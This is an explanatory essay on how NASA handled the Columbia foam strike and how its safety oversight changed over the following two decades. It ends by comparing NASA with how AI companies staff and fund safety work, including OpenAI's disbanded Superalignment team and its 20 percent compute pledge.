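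The second request for pictures came on 21 January. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, had employees on the Debris Assessment Team who wanted them, so he phoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson, to ask what it would take to get them. Austin then phoned a military liaison office. He said he was only gathering information, but an officer there wrote the next morning that his office was working on the request.

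That afternoon, the Debris Assessment Team held its first formal meeting and assigned Rocha to ask for pictures. He e-mailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's Engineering Directorate, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" The team went through Rocha's own managers mainly because Program managers had taken so little part in its work. But the Engineering Directorate was outside the Program, and Program managers later saw the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

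On the morning of 22 January, after Hale's call, the military started looking for equipment that could take the pictures. Hale also asked Mission Control to make the request official. Then Austin told Ham what he and Hale had done.

Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. She asked two senior Program and contractor managers, the manager on duty in the Mission Evaluation Room, and a flight director. They all said they hadn't asked for pictures and knew of no official request. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew its request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of making it.

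NASA told the military that it had found resources of its own. Personal notes that the Board obtained give different reasons for not getting pictures: NASA couldn't do anything about damage even if it saw some, and "The Program didn't want to spend the resources." Ham was also concerned that turning Columbia to show its wing would interrupt the science experiments. But the Board found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the pictures would be or how much they would cost. Nobody in the mission's operational chain of command had the clearance to know what the military could see.

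The Board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha asked by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing. He got no answer. |
| 21 January | Nobody asked astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film of the external tank, which might have shown the missing foam. |
| 21 January | Staff from NASA headquarters and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency discussed a possible request but took no action. |
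| 22 January | Hale got the military to start planning for pictures, and Ham had the work stopped. |
| 22 January | Michael Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the pictures with Mark Erminger of Johnson's safety office, who took no action. |
| 22 January | Card raised them with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, who took no action. |
| 23 January | Barbara Conte of Mission Control passed on Rocha's concern to a flight director, who replied that the Program did not want pictures. |
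| 29 January | Card discussed a military offer of pictures with William Readdy, the head of space flight, who accepted it only as a low priority. No pictures followed. |

### How the team read the refusal

On 21 January, Rocha asked Shack for outside imaging help. Late the next morning, Shack e-mailed Rocha, apparently in reply, that the Program's orbiter managers were "not requesting any outside imaging help".

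Ham's decision was partly a response to the request Page had made to Hale before the team began its analysis. The team's own request had reached Shack, but Ham later said she hadn't known the team wanted pictures. The Board found that the team never realized her decision was not meant as a direct or final answer to them.

If they had known, they could have repeated the request through the proper channel. Instead, they spent part of their second meeting wondering why managers had turned them down and whether their analysis was worth continuing. A United Space Alliance manager had told Madera that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious but could not cite anything that made it mandatory.

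On 23 January, Conte offered to pursue the pictures through Mission Control. Rocha declined because he thought the Program would have to agree and wouldn't change its mind without definitive data. Conte still raised Rocha's concern with the flight director, who wrote back that he considered it "a dead issue". The team held its third meeting that afternoon and discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its briefing for managers, but eventually dropped the idea.

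### Having to prove the danger

The Board concluded that managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. NASA was supposed to show that a flight was safe, but the Debris Assessment Team had to show that this one was unsafe before managers would get pictures of the wing. The team wanted the pictures because it couldn't tell how bad the damage was. The Rogers Commission had criticized the same reversal in the Challenger launch decision, when NASA managers expected a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe.

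The team briefed Don McCormack, the chief manager of the Mission Evaluation Room, at 7 a.m. on 24 January. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range. But they said their analysis did not show a threat to the flight.

An hour later, McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" and possibly significant tile damage, but no sign that the wing would burn through. Ham asked whether that meant they would only have to replace some tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed. He also said there was no issue if the foam had hit the RCC, which the engineers had barely analyzed. No one asked a technical question. Earlier in the meeting, another manager had reported telling the crew that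 there were "no concerns", and the official minutes did not mention the strike.

Ham had reason to ask for more when the responsible engineers reported that they had found no danger, though managers usually accept such reports. On 22 January, she had asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to endanger a shuttle. Austin replied "NO", and named the RCC panels among the most critical areas. The Board thought that Ham and the other senior managers had understood that they needed to know whether this particular piece had hit hard enough to cause a burn-through, but had done little to find out. Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003) concluded from the meeting transcripts that the managers did not believe foam could fatally damage the wing.

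### The safety staff

A safety engineer from Science Applications International Corporation, NASA's safety contractor, joined the Debris Assessment Team's discussions on 20 January. Safety representatives also attended meetings of the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team. The Board found them "present but passive". They went along with the analysis and its conclusions and raised no questions of their own.

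The safety staff mentioned the strike only twice in their console log for the flight. The second entry, on 28 January, records that a safety contractor in Mission Control asked whether any safety people had been involved in deciding that the strike was harmless. The contractor was told that a safety engineer had taken part in the analysis and agreed with it. That seems to have satisfied everyone, but the engineer was relying on the team's own work, so it was hardly an independent check.

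Card was more active, and three of the eight missed opportunities came from his attempts to raise the pictures with other officials. Erminger told Card he had heard the strike was "in-family", the opposite of its original classification. O'Connor, who had resigned from NASA in 1996 over the shuttle's management, had asked for a hazard assessment after the foam loss on STS-112. This time he said he would defer to shuttle managers, whom his office was supposed to check.

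Accounts of Card's conversation with Readdy on 29 January come from Readdy's own memorandum. He wrote that NASA would accept the military's offer, but only if the work did not interfere with anything else, because the Mission Management Team had found no danger. The New York Times (2003) reported that a top headquarters official had turned down an Air Force agency's offer of help. Furniss reported Gehman's testimony that bureaucracy had kept NASA from accepting an offer from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. These accounts may describe the same offer or separate ones, but NASA got no pictures.

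NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the "mere glimmer of a problem". That right would have done little to help Card, because Columbia was already in orbit and he needed someone with the authority to order pictures. Nobody in the safety offices appears to have had that authority.

### Why the engineers did not push harder

After reading Shack's e-mail on 22 January, Rocha wrote one in which he called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that severe tile damage in the wrong place could present "potentially grave hazards", and he cited the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so". The Board confirmed that he printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command, and that having raised the matter with Shack, he would defer to management's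 judgment.

Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators that people who questioned a shuttle mission's safety risked ridicule from peers and managers. The Board did not describe anyone being ridiculed over the foam. The closest example in its account was a call from Calvin Schomburg, a Johnson engineer whom managers trusted on heat protection. Boeing's analysts asked him why they were working so hard if managers thought the damage was minor, and he replied that the analysts were new and would learn from the exercise.

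The engineers' reasons, as the Board reported them, were about rank and reputation, not money. The Board put even more weight on how the work was organized. It called the Debris Assessment Team's lack of connection to the Mission Management Team and the Mission Evaluation Room the "single most compelling reason" for the poor communication.

The engineers had also partly reassured themselves. On 26 January, Rocha questioned two Boeing analysts about the last part of the analysis, on the landing gear door. He then told his managers that a strike there might damage the door but would not endanger the flight. He added that Ham had wrongly been led to believe two days earlier that all the analysis was finished. McCormack corrected this with her on 27 January. The same day, a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed that there was no danger, and they all said yes. Most of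 Johnson's structural engineers still wanted pictures but had given up trying to get them.

The engineers had accepted an uncertain analysis and stopped asking for the information that could have shown it was wrong, so they were probably not hiding a belief that the crew would die.

Bob Daugherty, a landing gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, and a colleague at Johnson worried that heat might get into the wheel well and burst the tires. Nobody had formally asked them to study this, so they arranged an after-hours simulation of a landing with two flat tires. The results suggested that such a landing would be very serious but survivable. Daugherty sent his favorable results to a wide group that included Rocha, but he shared the worst one only with his managers and a few engineers at Johnson. The Board criticized him and his managers for not telling the Mission Management Team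 about their concerns.

### What the managers said

Ham first spoke publicly about the flight on 22 July 2003. According to Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003), she said that she had never received a formal request for satellite pictures and that the matter had not come up at her team's meetings. She said she had accepted the results of the Boeing-led analysis.

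Ham may well have been right that she received no formal request. The Debris Assessment Team's only written request went to engineering managers, and the Board did not report that any of them passed it on to her. But she knew that somebody wanted pictures, because she had the military stop work on them. The Board also thought Austin had probably told her about White's call, made on behalf of people on the team. She phoned several managers to find out whether anyone had a requirement for pictures, but she did not call Rocha, which would have settled the question.

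Ham had relied heavily on Schomburg, who told managers that the strike was at most a maintenance problem. He knew that a large enough piece of foam could destroy a shuttle, but he expected this one to have gouged only two or three tiles. He was an expert in tiles, and the Board found that managers never properly considered the limits of his expertise. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference with Linda Hamm* (2003), a reporter asked Ham why she had consulted a tile expert and not an RCC expert. She said she couldn't recall whether an RCC expert had been in the room or on the line.

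Program managers argued, in public and in private, that engineers were obliged to raise safety concerns. The Board replied that leaders had "a corresponding and perhaps greater obligation" to create ways for engineers to be heard. It said managers were unaware of the engineers' concerns partly because of "their not asking or listening". The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet daily during the 16-day flight but met only five times. Spaceflight Now quoted the Board's view that people must always take responsibility for their actions, but that resignations and transfers alone would not solve NASA's problems.

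### Could NASA have saved the crew?

At the Mission Management Team's meeting on 21 January, Ham said "there is not much we can do about" the strike. The Board later asked NASA to work out whether that was true.

NASA's study assumed that managers had asked for pictures by 18 January, that the pictures were inconclusive, and that astronauts had found the damage on a spacewalk on 20 January. By limiting their activity, the crew could have made the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin last until the morning of 15 February. NASA was already preparing Atlantis for a launch on 1 March. By working around the clock, it could have had Atlantis ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's astronauts would then have crossed to Atlantis on spacewalks.

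The Board called this rescue "challenging but feasible". It would have needed trouble-free preparations and countdown, and NASA would have had to risk a second crew on a shuttle that might also lose foam. Alternatively, the astronauts could have tried to plug the hole in the wing with metal scavenged from the cabin and a bag of water that would freeze solid. They would still have had to bail out before landing, and NASA rated this option "high risk".

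The Board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had known for certain before 22 January that the damage was potentially catastrophic. NASA withdrew its request for pictures that morning, so any pictures from it would have come after the Board's cutoff. A rescue might still have worked, since the plan had five days to spare, but the crew would have started conserving supplies later. Page's request on 17 January was early enough, but it took five days to reach the military.

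## Did NASA's later reforms give safety staff their own money and authority?

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave some engineers and safety officers authority over technical rules, along with funding that didn't come from the projects they checked. The Board had recommended putting everyone who worked on shuttle safety under the headquarters safety office, but NASA didn't go that far. In 2025 NASA began losing staff quickly again, and its leaders started asking how much they should spend on oversight.

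### What the Board recommended

The Board decided to recommend changing who controlled the shuttle's technology. It had also considered recommending better management procedures, but thought these would have only a limited effect. It considered grounding the shuttle permanently and decided against it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to set up an "independent Technical Engineering Authority" with at least these duties:

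- maintain the technical standards for all shuttle projects
- act as the only body that could grant waivers from those standards
- analyze trends and risks, from single subsystems up to the whole enterprise
- own the failure analyses and the hazard reporting systems
- analyze the hazards that arise when parts of the shuttle affect each other
- decide what is and isn't an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch
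- approve the plan for recertifying the shuttles, which the Board wanted done before NASA flew them beyond 2010

NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or program costs.

The Board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have "direct line authority over the entire Space Shuttle Program safety organization" and be "independently resourced". The Rogers Commission had asked for direct authority in 1986, and GAO had asked for central funding in 1990. The Board also wanted the shuttle's integration office to cover the orbiter, which had largely stayed outside that office.

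Some of these duties address specific failures before Columbia's last flight. A technical authority, not the program manager, would have decided whether the foam loss on STS-112 was an anomaly. It would also have had to study how foam from the tank could damage the orbiter.

The list is weaker on flights already under way. In 2002 a task force supported by the research organization RAND told NASA that it had no truly independent safety function able to halt a mission. The task force proposed that three "keys" be required to certify a launch, held by NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety body. The Board didn't consider this a perfect solution, but wrote that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations or intervene after launch. The Board's formal recommendations cover launch readiness but don't explicitly cover intervening during a flight, which is when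 Columbia's engineers needed help.

### Why the Board cared who paid

A safety office could have either a veto or a separate budget without having the other. The Board thought that depending on the Program for money was harmful in itself. It objected to an arrangement in which programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them", and found that this weakened the safety offices as independent advisers and limited their ability to report problems.

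The arrangement went back to the early 1960s, when NASA's human space flight program paid for the agency's reliability and quality office. That office had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963. After the Apollo fire in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. NASA reorganized its safety staff again after Challenger but did not change who paid them.

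Normal accident theory, an account of why complex systems fail, holds that safeguards add complexity and so can cause failures themselves. The Board accepted that more layers of protection are not always the best choice. The technical authority it proposed partly avoids this problem because it would take over waivers and hazard analysis from the Program instead of reviewing the Program's work a second time.

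Before the next flight, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board required only a detailed plan for these organizational changes, to be followed by annual reports to Congress. It thought the changes themselves would take too long to require before then. But it warned that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time", and it expected some resistance inside NASA. It left enforcement to the White House and Congress, which had set NASA's budgets.

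### What NASA built

In July 2003, before the Board had reported, O'Keefe announced that the agency would create the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia. It opened that fall and borrows specialists from across NASA to run independent tests and analyses. The center has its own budget, whereas safety staff before the accident had to ask the Program to pay for any detailed study. However, its role is advisory, and it has no authority to stop a launch.

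NASA set up its first technical authority in early 2005. The chief engineer issued "warrants" to engineers, who each became responsible for the technical standards of a particular system or discipline. This arrangement was fairly close to what the Board had described. A NASA status report that SpaceRef published listed this Independent Technical Authority among the agency's main efforts to improve its technical work.

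Michael Griffin, who took over from O'Keefe in April 2005, soon replaced the warrants with a system that ran through the engineering and safety organizations at the field centers. In its later form, technical authority has three branches, for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The Administrator delegates it to a senior official for each branch, who delegates it to the centers.

There is a decent case for the change, because the centers had most of the engineers and a small group of warrant holders could easily have become detached from the work. But it left safety staff answering to center directors, which the Rogers Commission had tried to end in 1986. Unlike in 1986, program managers reported to headquarters on cost and schedule, so a center director was no longer in charge of both a program and the people checking it.

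NASA's project rules require that funding for people with technical authority come from outside the project they oversee. This is the closest the agency came to following the Board's advice on money. The rule does not cover every engineer or inspector who does safety work for a project, and projects can still pay for much of that work. A safety engineer's job may therefore depend on a project's budget, even though the officer who hears the engineer's concerns is paid from elsewhere.

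Staff can also file a Formal Dissent, which NASA's rules define as a substantive disagreement important enough to deserve a timely review and decision by higher management. Rodney Rocha, who printed an angry e-mail in 2003 but did not send it, might have used such a channel, though he would still have had to be willing to sign his name.

### NASA's reviews of itself in 2004

NASA also asked Goddard Space Flight Center director Al Diaz to lead a review of what the Board's report meant for the rest of the agency. According to NASA (2004), his team finished on 30 January 2004 and judged that 85 of the Board's 193 recommendations, observations and findings applied well beyond the shuttle. NASA's summary, quoted in SpaceRef's *People Is Hard*, listed 40 actions and seven goals.

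Thirteen of the items that applied across the agency were about organizational structure. In that part of its report, published by NASA, the team wrote that NASA's "safety and engineering organizations lack authority and independence". This was a notable admission because an internal team was agreeing with the Board and applying its criticism to the whole agency.

The team's recommendations were sometimes weaker than its criticisms. In its chapter on risk, the team called on NASA to stop accepting more and more risk without understanding the total. But the only goal it set there was to identify risk management processes and tools that all programs could use.

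NASA then hired BST, a consulting firm, and gave it 30 days to assess the agency's safety culture and write a plan for changing it. BST's *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, based on a staff survey and interviews, found teamwork and pride among employees, who worked particularly well with their immediate colleagues. But they were not fully comfortable raising safety concerns with managers, and the weakest survey results were for upward communication and for whether staff felt the organization supported them.

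BST's findings are closer to direct evidence about speaking up than the staffing counts and stress figures from 2000. One would expect these weaknesses if engineers had learned that nobody would back them. However, BST did its work a year after the accident, when everyone at NASA had read about engineers whose managers hadn't listened to them. It also covered the whole agency, and staff can feel unsupported for many reasons besides a tight budget.

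### The task group that checked the repairs

In 2005, a task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, concluded that NASA had met 12 of the Board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. The other three concerned stopping debris from the tank, making the orbiter tougher, and inspecting and repairing it in orbit. The group accepted NASA's plan for a technical authority, though the Board had required only a plan at that stage.

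Discovery launched on 26 July 2005. A large piece of foam came off its tank and missed the orbiter, and NASA didn't fly another shuttle for almost a year.

Seven members of the task group added a critical statement to its final report. In the text published by SpaceRef, they wrote that when requirements turn into "goals" as the work gets hard, everyone learns that "nothing is mandatory". They also suggested that NASA may have been wrong to accept all of the Board's recommendations before studying what they would involve. NASA already had a list of the shuttle's hardware risks and a program of upgrades, and its promise to carry out every recommendation cut short its normal process for weighing those risks and upgrades.

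I think this is a serious objection, and it applies to the Board as much as to NASA.

An agency that promises everything after a disaster will probably have to break some promises, and its staff will notice. One of the seven was Susan Helms, an astronaut who now chairs the Safety Panel.

### Safety officers who objected

The readiness review for the next shuttle flight, in June 2006, tested the new arrangements. Bryan O'Connor, still NASA's head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some foam ramps on the tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. The two men did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

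In January 2003, O'Connor deferred to shuttle managers over pictures of Columbia's wing. Three years later he opposed a launch on the record, and Administrator Griffin had to take personal responsibility for going ahead. That was a big improvement, but O'Connor still had no veto, and Griffin overruled him in large part because of the schedule.

A valve that controlled the flow of hydrogen gas broke on the shuttle flight before Discovery's planned February 2009 launch, and engineers couldn't at first show what a loose fragment would do. NASA postponed the launch several times while they ran more tests, and Discovery flew on 15 March. As the Board had wanted, NASA required evidence that the shuttle was safe to fly instead of making the doubters prove it was unsafe. The reforms may explain this, but so may the memory of the Columbia disaster six years earlier.

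### Cuts and dissent in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's budget by almost 25 percent and shutting down 19 working science missions, according to Science Friday's *NASA Employees Protest Cuts In Formal Dissent Letter* (2025). Congress rejected most of the cut the following January, but many employees had already left. NASA was relying on voluntary departures, as it had in the 1990s, and Wattles reported for CNN in *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke ‘rapid and wasteful changes’ at agency* that at least 3,000 employees were taking offers to resign.

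At a staff meeting on 25 June, NASA executives said they wanted to make technical authority more "efficient". Vanessa Wyche, the acting associate administrator, asked, "how much should we be spending on oversight?" That is a fair question for any agency, but Kraft's committee asked much the same question in 1995.

On 21 July, current and former employees answered with a letter to Sean Duffy, the interim Administrator. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* presents the letter as a Formal Dissent, addressed to Duffy as the last step in the chain of technical authority. The signatories wrote that this system should be changed only to improve safety, "not in anticipation of future budget cuts". They said a "culture of organizational silence" had developed over the previous six months and that it turned away from the lessons of Columbia. They dedicated the letter to the 17 astronauts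 who died in the Apollo fire and the two shuttle accidents.

The letter had 287 signatories when CNN reported on it, and 156 of them were anonymous. At least 55 were current employees. The total later reached 363, about half of them anonymous. Their caution is understandable, because managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had put about 140 workers on leave after a similar letter that month.

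The letter is weak evidence of how most NASA employees felt. Its signatories were self-selected, many had already left, and most of their complaints were about science missions, contracts and diversity programs. But it shows that some people who could use the reformed channels thought it safer to protest anonymously.

Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut, signed the letter but told CNN that NASA may have become too averse to risk after Columbia and that some changes to technical authority might be welcome. However, he had "very little confidence" that this administration would make them properly. NASA's press secretary, Bethany Stevens, replied that the agency "will never compromise on safety" and would design any staff reductions to protect safety-critical jobs.

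### The Starliner flight

By then NASA was investigating a dangerous flight from the year before. Boeing's Starliner capsule launched on 5 June 2024 with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. On the way to the space station, five of the capsule's thrusters stopped working and it temporarily lost some control over its movement.

NASA kept the capsule at the station while engineers studied the thrusters, then brought it back empty. The flight lasted 93 days, according to Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. The astronauts stayed on the station and came home in a SpaceX capsule about nine months after launch.

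NASA's 2024 decision to return Boeing's Starliner without its crew is the clearest recent case of the agency refusing to put astronauts on a doubtful spacecraft. Boeing had argued that Starliner was safe enough to bring them back. Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, cited the loss of Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. But NASA presented it as a joint decision, so it's hard to say how much the safety office contributed. NASA also had another capsule that could bring the crew home, which made caution much easier than it would have been for Columbia.

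NASA did not declare a mishap or a high-visibility close call during the flight, even though the capsule partly lost control close to the station. In its report for 2025, the Safety Panel wrote that this went against the intent of NASA's own rules and weakened the agency's ability to learn from what had happened. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that the panel also found the lack of a declaration left NASA and Boeing staff confused about who could make decisions and who was responsible for the risk.

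This is uncomfortably similar to STS-112, when managers also avoided a label that would have required a formal response. The Board had wanted to take that decision away from the people running the flights.

An independent team began investigating Starliner's crew flight test in February 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. NASA released the team's report a year later and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The category covers expensive damage as well as deaths, so sharing it doesn't mean the events were equally grave. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reported that the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware. Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator,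 said that Boeing built the capsule but NASA "accepted it and launched two astronauts to space". Boeing replied that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and significant changes to its culture.

### What the Safety Panel found in 2026

The Safety Panel released its 2025 report in February 2026. NASA summarized the panel's main concerns as workforce, acquisition, budgets, the growing complexity of human spaceflight and technical authority, which was still a concern more than 20 years after the Board's report.

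NASA now buys some of its crewed spaceflight as a service. The company owns the spacecraft, and a fixed-price contract limits NASA's involvement in the design. The panel thought this kind of contract had conflicted with NASA's responsibility for managing risk and had held the agency back from asserting itself over Starliner. A safety officer may be fully independent of NASA's managers but still have little authority over a contractor. The panel recommended contracts that give NASA enough technical insight and oversight to do its job.

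It also recommended that NASA make the rules on declaring mishaps unambiguous and rethink Artemis III, a planned Moon landing. It judged that NASA could not carry out that mission, as then designed, "with appropriate margins of safety". Two days after the report came out, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis program. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence, since NASA had been discussing the changes for a while.

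The panel was blunter about the space station's budget than the Board had been about the shuttle's. It wrote that significant budget cuts had pushed the station program "to the brink of safe operations". It thought that with fewer supply flights, spare parts and staff, a broken component or a late cargo ship could now force NASA to bring American crew members home early.

The panel also worried about the number of experienced people leaving. SpaceQ reported that NASA expected to have roughly 15,000 staff by the end of 2026, its smallest workforce since 1960. That is below even the 17,500 its leaders aimed for in the 1990s.

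Isaacman welcomed the report and said NASA was already changing how it buys spacecraft. He also planned to rebuild the agency's own expertise by converting some contractor jobs to civil service ones, which would reverse part of what NASA did to the shuttle workforce in the 1990s. Speaking for the panel, Helms praised NASA's "impressive efforts" in 2025 to improve how it handles risk despite the turbulence around it.

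## How have AI companies staffed and funded their safety teams?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build some of the most capable AI models, but none of them seems to publish how much staff, money or compute it gives to safety. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train, test and run the models, and researchers can't study a large model without it. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own statements, former employees and estimates based on public profiles.

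The main difference from NASA is that these companies are growing. The shuttle program lost about a third of its budget in a decade, and NASA cut safety jobs during that time. The Information reported, apparently in late 2023, that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 in the same year. In a company growing that fast, a safety team can keep hiring and still become a smaller share of the staff. A team of 25 would be 6.7 percent of a company of 375 people, but only 3.2 percent of one with 770.

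A falling share can be harmless, but it becomes a problem if the work that needs checking grows faster than the staff who check it, as happened at Marshall before the Challenger accident.

### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a research team called Superalignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and the team would work out how to do this for systems much smarter than humans. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment.

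OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a team that aimed to solve the main technical problems of alignment within four years. Existing methods relied on people judging what an AI system did, which would stop working once the system was too clever for people to follow. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then run it on a vast amount of compute. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

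Leike tweeted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one, so the new team added fewer safety researchers than the announcement might have suggested.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than eleven months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised compute. The team's compute came out of the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals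 and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

The team did publish some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had held up its more ambitious ideas.

Something similar happened at NASA's Johnson Space Center in 1990, when a project with other priorities controlled the money for safety work and refused a request for more.

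Still, the refusals alone don't show that OpenAI singled out safety. Chips were scarce, and Kahn didn't report how often OpenAI refused other research teams' flex requests. His sources were also anonymous and mostly gave the team's side.

After resigning in May 2024, Leike gave a similar account under his own name. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. According to Goldman (2024), he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to make the cultural change he thought the company needed.

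Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of the board, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, while Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. They thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. If the majority was right, the team's resources depended heavily on one executive's standing with his colleagues. By contrast, the director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years.

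The team had about 25 members when OpenAI told them it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Goldman, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold their work into its broader research. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". By Kahn's account of their reply, they intended to emphasize testing the models under development more than theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

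That is a defensible priority, since models already in development could cause harm sooner than a hypothetical superintelligence. But it didn't address the complaint about compute, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked about the complaint.

Some of Kahn's sources were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticized it in public. This gave people at OpenAI a financial reason to keep quiet, whereas the engineers who held back during Columbia's last flight talked about rank and reputation. Altman said he had been unaware of the equity clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

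More researchers left over the summer. In August, a Fortune (2024) report on OpenAI's AGI safety staff listed eight further departures, including John Schulman, another founder. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a single AI system as capable as a person.) NASA had similarly lost experienced people through buyouts in the 1990s.

### A share of what, over what period?

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody at OpenAI had set a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The source didn't know whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of it in the last year. The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years", which could include chips the company had not yet bought.

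The wording makes a large difference. For example, a hypothetical company that had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and doubled its total every year would have 800 units in the fourth year.

| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
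| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 percent of each year's total | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous version of the pledge would provide 15 times as much compute as the least generous. Even 20 units a year would be only 2.5 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year, because the pledge was based on a fixed amount of compute while the company's total kept growing.

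"Secured" is also vague, since it could cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or include those it had ordered under contract. OpenAI didn't say whether it was counting chips, hours of use or dollars.

OpenAI also didn't promise the compute to a single team. Its announcement committed the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said that many teams would contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them. OpenAI treated the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate work but didn't explain how to tell the two apart. It could therefore have counted work elsewhere in the company towards the 20 percent.

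There is good evidence that the Superalignment team asked for compute and didn't get it, and that it received far less than 20 percent. The evidence that OpenAI as a whole broke its promise is weaker, because more than three of the four years remained when the team closed. In theory, the company could have put most of the compute into the final year, but that was hard to believe after it disbanded the team it had called its "chief basic research bet."

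For its pledge to be checkable, the company would have had to specify an amount for each quarter and name an outsider to confirm it. NASA's figures also had faults, such as the claimed 40 percent cut to the shuttle budget, but outsiders could recalculate that figure because NASA and its auditors had published the amounts behind it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also softened or dropped earlier voluntary commitments to pause development.

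### What the companies disclose now

Those findings came from the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, none of which directly measures safety headcount or compute. A company could probably raise its grade by publishing more documents without hiring anyone.

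In a survey, the institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical employees on each safety research team, with each person counted once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was "10+".

A Bloomberg columnist had also asked companies for figures earlier in 2026 and got none. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that she then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4 percent.

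| Company | Index grade | What the company says about its safety staff | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Several teams, including alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and a frontier red team | Glass.ai estimated 119 people |
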